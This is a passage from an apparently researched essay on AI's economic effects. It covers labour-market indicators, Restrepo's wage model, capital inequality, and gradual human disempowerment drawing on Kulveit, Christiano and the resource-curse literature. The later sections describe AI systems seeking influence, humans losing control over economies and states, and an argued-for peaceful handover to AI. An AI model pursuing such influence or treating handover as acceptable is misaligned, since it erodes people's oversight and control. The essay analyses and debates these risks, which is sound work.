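| 6 | 0.8% | 12.8% |

After two years the difference is still only 0.4 points. Unemployment can move that much for reasons unrelated to AI. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) cites natural disasters and economic disruptions as reasons why AI's effect is hard to isolate. By the time that effect is obvious in the total, mass unemployment may be a year or two away.

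How an effect changes over time is more informative than its size, and so far the payroll data favour forecasts of gradual change. The gap for young workers grew by about 0.5 percentage points a month over the 32 months to July 2025, when it reached 15%, and by about 0.4 points a month over the next 11 months, reaching 19% in June 2026. AI systems became far better at coding and other office tasks during those 11 months, but the gap did not widen any faster. People who expect a steep curve can reply that firms need time to reorganise around new models, but if so, the gap should start to widen faster in the next year or two.

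### Indicators that would separate them

Some measures should react before total unemployment does.

| Indicator | If AI changes work gradually | If this is the start of a steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for young workers in exposed jobs | Widens slowly or levels off | Widens faster each year |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Keep their jobs | Start to lose them, through layoffs as well as less hiring |
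| Output per worker in exposed industries | Rises modestly | Rises faster each year |
| Wages and employment in exposed jobs | Wages hold up | Both fall |
| Share of AI use that replaces people | Stays near half | Climbs towards 90% |
| Labour share | Falls slightly | Falls by several points within a few years |

Most workers are experienced, so evidence about them matters most here. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no general gap yet between experienced workers' employment in jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. But in occupations with few graduates, such a gap has opened for workers up to the age of 30, so experience may protect people less there. They also cite a study that found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

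The main white-collar industries, which include finance, information and professional services, produce over 40% of US output. Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026) reports that they have kept growing while losing jobs since late 2022, so their output per worker has risen. Pandemic over-hiring followed by layoffs could produce the same rise without AI, but that correction can happen only once. If output per worker keeps accelerating through 2027, over-hiring will no longer be a good explanation.

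Wages help show why employment is falling, because weaker demand for workers should eventually lower pay, while a shortage of applicants would raise it. According to Karger and colleagues, Davis found in 2026 that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged since late 2022 but wages had not fallen. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimated that real wage growth had dropped by 6.7% in the occupations where people use Claude most, but found no detectable effect on employment. Wages usually adjust slowly, and base salaries leave out bonuses and shares, so flat pay is only weak evidence that demand for these workers has held up.

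McCrory points to evidence that people tend to use Claude as a "thought partner", which fits the gradual story. A rise in the share of AI use that replaces people would be worrying mainly if employment in the same occupations fell too, because someone who hands one task to AI may spend the time saved on another. The table's figures for this share come from the Anthropic Institute's modest and extreme scenarios.

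Those two scenarios also end up about 14 percentage points apart on the labour share. A change of about one point would be hard to attribute to AI, because profits rise and fall with the business cycle. A fall of several points that continued through good and bad years for profits would be much harder to explain without AI.

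## Wages and income once machines can do all valuable work

People still do most paid work, so economists have to use models, rather than labour-market data, to estimate what people would earn if machines could do all of it. In Restrepo's model (*We Won't be Missed*, 2025), people still earn wages, possibly higher than today's, but almost all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

### Restrepo's two premises

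Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AGI will arrive and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to use a finite amount of compute to do all the work people now do. Automating all of that work would then be possible, but not necessarily worthwhile.

The definition covers physical work, since Restrepo counts the energy machines need as part of compute. It also covers work that seems to need a human. Restrepo argues that someone who prefers human therapists might still choose an AI that knew them perfectly, never got tired and was as skilled as the world's best therapists.

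The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more expensive, for output to keep growing. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. It might include hospitality, crafts, customer support and even the work of judges, though Restrepo stresses that the boundary depends on what people in the future want.

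AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not expand that work fast enough. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

### Why wages stop rising with compute

For example, an imaginary economy needs design and repairs, and its output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. One unit of compute does one unit of design, and each of 100 workers does one unit of repairs. The table compares the case where only people can do repairs with the case where AI can do them too, using four units of compute per unit of repairs.

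| Compute | Output, only people do repairs | Wage | Output, AI can do repairs | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 2 | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 2,600 | 1 | 4% |

With 100 units of compute, AI could do repairs, but the compute is worth more in design, so people do all the repairs. At 400 units, a repair costs the same whether a person or a machine does it. Beyond that point, AI does some of the repairs, and wages stop rising no matter how much compute the economy adds.

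Before that point, output depends on compute multiplied by labour, so more compute makes each worker more valuable. Afterwards, a worker who does one repair simply frees four units of compute for something else. Each unit adds a quarter of a unit of output, so the worker earns exactly one. If all work is bottleneck work, output in Restrepo's model approaches

$$Y=A\left(Q+\sum_s c_sH_s\right)$$

Here $Q$ is total compute, $A$ is the output from one unit of it, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $c_s$ is the compute needed to replace one of them in the most compute-intensive work they can do. The wage for skill $s$ is $A\times c_s$, because an employer who had to pay more would use compute instead.

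People in supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than this limit. There are already enough of them to keep their wages low, so automating their work isn't worth the compute.

The limit can rise in another version Restrepo describes, where AI does scientific research and better technology multiplies the output of both people and compute. If compute grew 20% a year and this made technology improve 10% a year, the equations imply that wages would grow 10% a year and output 30%. Because wages would grow more slowly than output, workers' share of income would shrink towards zero.

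### How small labour's share could get

Since no wage can exceed the value of the compute that would replace the worker, labour's share of income cannot exceed people's share of total computing power, counting people as compute:

$$\text{Labour share}\ \le\ \frac{\sum_s c_sH_s}{Q+\sum_s c_sH_s}$$

Restrepo puts the world's compute at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, and uses a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> for one person. If one person is equivalent to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, eight billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The limit on labour's share then falls to 1% when total compute reaches about 8 × 10<sup>27</sup>, eight million times Restrepo's figure for today. The last column shows how long that would take if compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as AI computing capacity recently has.

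| Operations per second to replace a person | Growth in compute before the limit is 50% | Growth before the limit is 1% | Years to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 8,000-fold | 800,000-fold | 14 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 80,000-fold | 8 million-fold | 17 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 8 million-fold | 800 million-fold | 21 |

The years are counted from 2023, because Restrepo's figure for today comes from an estimate made then. They also hold only if AI can do all work, which it cannot yet. Growth of 2.6-fold is much faster than in the past. Between 1980 and 2007 the world's compute grew only a thousandfold, and at that rate the figure in the middle row would be 62 years.

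Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo, doubt that fast growth can last. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If hardware and algorithms both stop improving, doubling the amount of computing will require twice the spending.

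Better algorithms would lower labour's share sooner, because AI would need less compute to replace a person. A tenfold improvement would cut the 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> to 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If algorithms became three times more efficient every year, roughly the recent rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the 17 years would shrink to about eight.

Workers' wages rise when AI gets more efficient at other people's jobs and fall when it gets more efficient at their own. In the invented economy, cutting the compute for a repair from four units to one would halve repairers' wages, while cutting the compute for design by the same factor would double them. If AI becomes ten times more efficient at everything, wages stay the same, because each worker saves a tenth as much compute but each unit of compute is worth ten times more.

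### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

Many economists answer fears about wages with the principle of comparative advantage, as Herbert Simon did in 1960. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, republished 2026) gives an example in which a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but society gains more if the AI does the engineering and the human practices medicine.

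Some division of work like this always makes both sides better off than not trading. But the doctor's pay depends on how much compute is worth in other uses. In Smith's example, the AI needs a fifth of a unit of compute to match an hour of the doctor's work. If compute became so plentiful that its best remaining use was worth $50 a unit, the AI could replace that hour for $10. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage and a job, but could not charge more than $10 an hour.

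Smith replies that compute will never become that cheap, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for it. Recent rental prices for AI chips lend this some support. In June 2026, Patel pointed out that renting Nvidia's H100 cost more than it had three years earlier, although better chips had come out since. In Restrepo's basic model, which has no such effect, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant, and so do wages.

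Restrepo explains why no bottleneck would be left to people alone, although comparative advantage seems to imply that people and AI should specialise in different work. If AI did only some kinds of bottleneck work, output from those would keep growing while output from the rest stayed fixed. The economy would then gain more from using extra compute on the work holding it back. Similarly, in trade theory, a very large country trading with a tiny one may keep producing both goods, and its costs then set the prices.

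In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett argues that wages can be too low to buy food even when comparative advantage holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output is proportional to $L^{0.6}K^{0.3}W^{0.1}$, where $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital and $W$ is land. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 while capital and land stay fixed, wages fall by 94%. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, they fall by half, because land is still fixed. Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett expects it may do so for many years, but not forever. Even at 1% annual growth, productivity would multiply by about 10<sup>129</sup> in 30,000 years, which is hard to imagine in a finite universe.

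In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence because workers died and labour became scarce again. If AI can replace people, a shortage of workers no longer raises wages, and they can fall to the cost of running the AI. Barnett gave a one-in-three chance that this would push wages below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance by 2125.

Smith agrees with Barnett that horses lost their work despite a comparative advantage, because they needed city land and human care that became more valuable in other uses. Smith accepts that people could lose their work in the same way if AI competes with them for energy and land, and he would limit data centres' use of both. They disagree about which resource will be scarce. Smith thinks it could be chips, which people do not need to live, and notes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed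 little. Barnett expects it to be land and energy in the long run.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Wages may also rise for a long time before they fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh model an economy in which AI takes over more and more tasks. As Noahpinion summarises it, workers earn a growing premium while some tasks still need them, and lose it abruptly when AI can do everything. If people always keep a few essential tasks, wages can rise without limit. Scarce land and energy lower wages in the long run, while innovation by AI raises them.

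The simple economy with an elasticity of 0.5 shows why the fall is so sudden. In the next table, the wage starts at 1 and AI's total capacity stays fixed at either 9 or 99 times that of all people combined. Only the range of tasks AI can do changes.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Wage, AI capacity 9 times people's | Wage, AI capacity 99 times people's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
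| 75% | 4.0 | 13 |
| 90% | 1 | 30 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

At first, AI produces so much in the tasks it can do that the work left to people becomes scarce and valuable. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, people crowd into fewer of them and AI capacity is spread over more. Eventually an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. With the larger AI capacity, wages fall by 97% between 90% and 99% automation, although output rises from 55 to 100. More compute delays the fall but makes it steeper. Korinek's talk *The economics of transformative AI* describes the same path, in which wages rise until automation reaches a threshold and then suddenly collapse.

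Workers in this example never earn less than they would without any AI. Restrepo proves a similar result for average wages by imagining that a group of workers moves to a zone without AI and works as before, producing what they used to earn. If markets are efficient, this move cannot raise total output, so the workers must already add at least that much to output in the economy with AI. But individual workers can still lose, and the comparison is with an economy that has no compute at all. Thompson and colleagues point out that it does not show whether workers gain compared with today, when machines already do some of the work and make people more productive. For example, a proof that a wage cannot fall below 1 does not rule out a fall from 30 to 1.

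Restrepo's proof also fails if land or energy is scarce, since people in the zone without AI would need some of it. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and land income would still rise, but that helps only people who own land.

Whether wages fall before machines can do all valuable work depends on what limits automation. If AI is capable of every task but chips are scarce, total wages rise smoothly, as in the design and repairs example. If chips are plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as an algorithm for it appears, wages can jump up or down, and they always fall for people once AI can do the last of their tasks. Thompson and colleagues expect chips to limit automation of some tasks and AI's capabilities to limit automation of others.

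### Paying for a person

A different objection to Restrepo is that some work loses its value when a machine does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators want to see athletes struggle. Such work would not stop the economy from growing, but it could keep people employed.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that such work will become more important as people get richer. About 40% of US workers were in farming in 1900, compared with less than 2% today. Food became cheap, people could only eat so much, and they spent the extra money on other things. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Imas expects the next shift to favour the "relational sector", where a person's involvement is part of what the customer pays for. This sector includes teaching, therapy, hospitality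 and art.

In an experiment by Imas and Mandel, people bid real money for art prints. A human-made print gained 44% in value when it was the only copy, while an AI-made print gained only 21%. This is good evidence that people value human art differently from AI art, but much weaker evidence about nursing or teaching, where few customers pay for something that others cannot get.

Imas claims only that labour's share will not fall to zero, not that it will stay where it is. In a debate that Patel hosted, the economist Philip Trammell doubted even this. He imagined a Mongolian economist of the distant past who expects machines to satisfy all demand for horses, yogurt and yurts, leaving people to spend their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other machine-made goods, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Imas agreed that labour's share could disappear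 if new machine-made goods appear quickly enough.

Patel added that the richest people invest most of their wealth instead of spending it. Robots could carry out that investment without human help. If half of consumer spending goes to human services, but the economy reinvests 80% of its income in machines, workers receive at most 10% of income. Imas replied that investment becomes less attractive once people have enough machine-made goods, so the rich would consume more. Imas also said that economists lack the data to settle this. They would have to measure how much more people pay when a human does one part of a service, such as giving a patient a diagnosis, and AI does the rest.

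### Who owns the capital

If most income goes to capital, a person's income depends mainly on how much capital they own. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra machines made workers scarcer relative to machines, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. They expect him to be right after full automation, when machines can produce without workers.

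Capital is already much less equally distributed than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth scores 0.75, and ownership of public shares scores over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half hold around half of their wealth in property, typically an ordinary home, which would gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel think income inequality might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

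Unequal saving would widen the gap further. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year on it, but one reinvests half of its earnings and the other reinvests 90%. After 50 years, the second family would have about 6.5 times as much wealth as the first. The rich may also earn higher returns, because many fast-growing AI companies are private and closed to small investors. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine cheap labour with imported machines.

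Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be worldwide because robot factories could move to wherever taxes were lowest.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that labour's share could fall a long way without approaching zero. Investors keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and investors want another 3%, the next machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines there already are. If returns fall below that, capital stops growing, perhaps when its share of income is 70% or 80%. This is also an objection to Restrepo, who assumes that compute keeps growing and does not model why anyone would pay for it.

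Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers by reducing investment and so lowering wages. This holds while production still requires both workers and machines. In the design and repairs economy, halving the compute from 400 units to 200 cuts wages by 29%. But halving it from 10,000 to 5,000 does not change wages, because by then they depend only on the cost of replacing a worker. A capital tax would therefore be riskier during the transition than after it, though it would still slow growth afterward.

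Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, need not discourage saving, but would not stop wealth from becoming concentrated. Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, but only about 5% of world income comes from natural resources, so taxing them could not by itself raise enough to limit inequality.

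Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* questions whether inequality would matter if robots could give everyone whatever they wanted. It also describes as implausible the idea that AI this capable would remain under human control and subject to today's property laws. This objection applies to any forecast of who will own the machines, because such forecasts assume the owners can control them.

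Low wages do not have to mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while living standards rise, because people will have other income. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company with a stake in automation, but their prediction is arithmetically possible. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 while total wages fall from 60 to 30. Sharing out a tenth of capital income would give people another 97, bringing their total income to 127, about twice what they used to earn. If output rose only to 120, it would take a third of capital income just to replace the lost wages. In the debate with Imas, Trammell thought it possible but unlikely that AI would replace many workers while barely raising output.

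Governments could share the gains by sending everyone money or by giving everyone shares in companies. Imas worries that people who depend on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power, and sees shares as safer because people would own them. But the value of the shares would depend on which companies the government chose, and a government that picked today's leading AI firms might miss a robotics company that later overtakes them.

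## How people could lose influence when their work is no longer needed

People without wages would depend on dividends or government payments, and therefore on whoever ran the companies and the government. Workers have some leverage over both today because they can strike, resign or refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people would lose this leverage, and eventually almost all influence over their societies, if AI could replace them in nearly every role. In this scenario, companies, governments and individuals would each gradually hand more tasks and decisions to AI because it was profitable or convenient, without any AI system having to seize power.

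### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" in a broader sense than most AI researchers do. They call an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because none of them can run without human labour and thought.
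3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Economies and states already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Economies, cultures and states influence one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

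People have implicit control over what the economy produces because they work and spend money. Someone in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. In the US, consumer spending is about 70% of national output and pay for labour is about 60%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for one another. If AI did the work, former workers would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what they wanted. Strikes and boycotts would also be less effective, because people would have less labour and money to withhold.

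Governments depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials who apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence explains much of what governments do for citizens. For example, governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Dependence also limits what rulers can do, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI weapons might not refuse, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

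The claim about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruined its followers used to have limited spread, because communities that adopted it tended to fail. If AI systems could spread an ideology among themselves, it would no longer need healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney as an early example. Sydney was an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Stories about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Patterns made by AI can evidently pass from one model to another, though Kulveit and colleagues accept that this one has done little harm.

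Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can use their wealth to influence governments, which could make it harder for a government to repair a failing economy by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes. Even if the government succeeded, people living on its payments would be vulnerable in a new way, because it would have gained leverage over them after they had lost their economic leverage over it.

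### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could keep their wealth, or even get richer, while controlling a shrinking share of what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while the part that serves people grows from 70 to 700. People are ten times richer, but the part that serves them has fallen from 70% of the economy to 7%. The rest might be spent on building more and more data centres for purposes nobody chose.

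An essay from the blog No Set Gauge, quoted in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, describes the best case as a society like Norway, but much richer, more unequal and very static, with its wealth coming from AI instead of oil. Everyone would have a high standard of living, but people without a lot of capital would have no chance of affecting the wider world.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, which is also how Barnett expects wages to fall below subsistence. Once companies earn little of their revenue from people, they might stop maintaining supply chains that only people use.

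Relative disempowerment follows fairly directly if AI earns most of the income and makes most of the decisions. Absolute disempowerment would also require property rights, welfare payments and political protection to fail, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

People also disagree about whether relative disempowerment would be bad. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own goals. Others think sophisticated AI systems could deserve a share in the future, much as human children do, and that a peaceful handover would then be acceptable.

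### Why aligned AI might not prevent it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems is not enough, because society as a whole could move in a direction nobody wanted even if every system followed its instructions.

Suppose ten insurers use AI that obeys their managers perfectly. One lets the AI settle claims without human review and cuts its prices by 20%. The other nine have to do the same or lose their customers, even if all ten managers would prefer to keep the reviewers. Making the AI more obedient would not help, because it already does what each manager asks. To keep the reviewers, the managers would need an agreement or a law that applied to all of them.

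Obedient AI could even make things worse. Soldiers have sometimes protected civilians by refusing unlawful orders, though a ruler would consider those soldiers badly aligned. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if successfully controlled, would not challenge authority out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive to governments that want more control. It therefore matters a great deal whether "aligned" AI obeys whoever operates it or would refuse some orders, such as an order to help cancel an election.

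An earlier version of the argument depends more on alignment failing. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expected machine learning to make people much better at achieving goals they can measure, but not at achieving what they care about. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might end up suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has an effect. People would correct such problems until the corrections became too complicated for human reasoning and they had to automate those too.

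Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and also described a more sudden failure, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating. He presented both as results of failing to make AI try to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if that problem were solved.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies invest in people partly because people bring in taxes and profits. For example, a government that builds a school gets workers who earn more and pay more tax. If AI produced nearly all of that revenue, schools and hospitals would no longer pay for themselves, and governments would have less reason to build them.

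Contrary to a common view, jobs may not be safe even if people will always prefer a human to do them. Parents may well want human teachers, but a government with no need for educated workers might not pay teachers, and parents without wages could not.

Many countries rich in oil or minerals are poorer and worse governed than one would expect, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after it, and Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison. Researchers have studied oil states for decades, so this part of the argument can be checked against evidence.

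### What oil revenue did to governments

In the best-known test, Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil wealth tended to make states less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross tested three explanations:

- **Rentier effect:** Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people demand less say.
- **Repression effect:** Oil money pays for stronger security forces.
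- **Modernisation effect:** Growth based on oil does not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that usually help democracy.

Ross found at least limited support for all three, but the link between taxes and democracy is still disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy.

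Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries can mislead. A country with a weak government might rely on oil because it failed to develop other industries, and might be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. They therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

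Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only larger producers count as oil states. The result held for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990. Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but the pattern is visible even in simple counts.

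Their explanation is that governments outside the West began to collect the profits from their oil in the 1970s, by nationalising the industry or renegotiating their contracts. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies had kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West.

Countries also vary widely around these averages. According to work by Thad Dunning cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbours. Norway's fuel exports were over 13% of its output in 1995, a larger share than Iran's in 1983. Yet Norway remained a democracy and built a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

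Dictatorships with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) nevertheless lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in "abject poverty".

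Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because it could detect most threats early and defeat an uprising with cheap drones.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The strongest evidence from oil states is that oil has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980. There is much weaker evidence that oil money destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years before it found oil. On this evidence, AI revenue would be more likely to keep an existing dictatorship in power than to end elections in a country that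 has held them for generations.

Who receives the money also matters. In the definition of a rentier state that Ross discusses, the revenue comes from foreigners, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help produce it. AI revenue could easily meet the last condition, but it goes to AI companies, often from customers in their own country. The oil curse appeared only after governments took the profits from oil companies. If AI companies kept most of their profits, the main danger would be their power over governments. Taxing them heavily or nationalising them would reduce that danger, but would make the government more like that of an oil state.

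The type of tax could affect how much influence people keep. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on AI use, perhaps 10%, that only final customers would pay and that governments would collect where people used the AI. A government that relied on this tax would have some reason to care whether ordinary people had money to spend. That reason would be weaker if the money came from the government, which would then be taxing its own payments.

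In other respects, AI could be worse than oil. Oil states still need human soldiers, officials and engineers, and their rulers have a reason to develop other industries because they know the oil may run out. AI could replace the soldiers and officials too, and it would not run out.

### Whether owning capital would be enough

People without jobs could still own the machines and live on the profits, much as aristocrats lived on rents, but they could still lose influence. Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, points out that aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence.

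Millidge sees several reasons why the same could happen to humanity. The most valuable capital shifted from land to factories, and much of the growth came from new firms that were hard for outsiders to invest in. Even today, an index fund holds established companies but few start-ups. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and this gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that thought faster than any human owner.

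Millidge adds that even a small leak of wealth to AI systems would compound. If a share $\ell$ of the value goes to them in each "economic generation", people's share of capital after $n$ generations is

$$(1-\ell)^n$$

The next table assumes that the economy doubles in each generation.

| Share leaking to AI each generation | Generations until people own only half | Growth of the economy by then |
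|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>-fold |
| 10% | 7 | About 100-fold |
| 50% | 1 | 2-fold |

Millidge uses 1% to illustrate the point, but at that rate people would keep most of the capital until the economy had grown more than any physical economy plausibly could. The argument therefore works only if the rate is much higher. Millidge thinks established owners keep less than half of new value today, which would put the economy in the last row. But the newcomers who get the rest, such as company founders, are people, as were the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats, so their success does not show that humanity would lose its wealth to machines.

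For that to happen, AI systems would have to own property or control it in practice. The law does not currently let them own it, though *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a legal entity for AI agents, the A-corp, and accepts that successful A-corps would accumulate resources. Control in practice is the more immediate worry, and it depends heavily on alignment. A reader of Millidge's post replied that if AI managers and workers were fully loyal to their owners, the owners would no longer need to worry about managers pursuing their own interests, and people would probably keep most of the capital.

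Ownership would protect only those who own something, and wealth is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel add that if AI made the world more stable, there might be fewer of the upheavals that have broken up large fortunes.

Millidge expects most people to live better than they do now for decades or even centuries, while their share of the economy shrinks. He also expects them to keep political power longer than economic power.

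### Votes, pensioners and children

*How to Count AIs* also relies on political power as the remedy, since people would still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but think they could lose much of their meaning because politicians might depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, to write those laws and even to explain existing law.

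A vote also has force only if someone carries out the result. Presidents who lose elections leave office partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying them if they stayed. If AI systems did those jobs, whether a losing president left would depend on whether the systems switched to following the winner's instructions. Automation does not have to make elections meaningless, because people could require this switch by law and design the systems to make it, but they would have to do so before the systems were in place.

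Pensioners seem to show that people can have influence without working. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments pay them pensions and compete for their votes. Children cannot vote, but governments still spend heavily on their education and health.

But both groups live among people who do work. Parents vote and pay taxes, and a government that educates children gets future workers. Pensioners have working relatives, and human officials and police would have to enforce any decision to take their pensions away. In a fully automated society, nobody would have this indirect protection. Still, pensioners are good evidence that votes can protect a group for decades after its members stop working, which is more protection than we would expect from the argument about incentives.

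### Noticing the drift and resisting it

Aligned AI could also help people protect their influence. It might explain what a 2,000-page bill would do, or show that a ministry no longer acts on complaints. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining.

But people can understand a problem and still be unable to stop it. Christiano expected states that slowed down to fall behind quickly, both economically and militarily. AI would therefore help most if it let rival governments agree on limits and check that everyone was keeping to them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some such problems, but that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply. One likely reason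 is that whoever gained the power would have little incentive to share it afterwards.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the more basic objection that gradual scenarios like this one treat society as passive. They include feedback that worsens the risks but none that slows them. They also assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, China and the US already regulate it very differently.

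Jedlička cites many historical examples of resistance. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval, or "social singularity", before the AI exists. This upheaval might stop AI development, but a failed revolt could strengthen those in power.

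Workers' resistance to automation is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep their influence. The Luddites did not stop the looms, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts from people, which automation would change. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, while employers and governments still need workers. Jedlička concedes that society could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an upheaval interrupted them, and by then a strike might achieve little.

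### Which premises carry the conclusion

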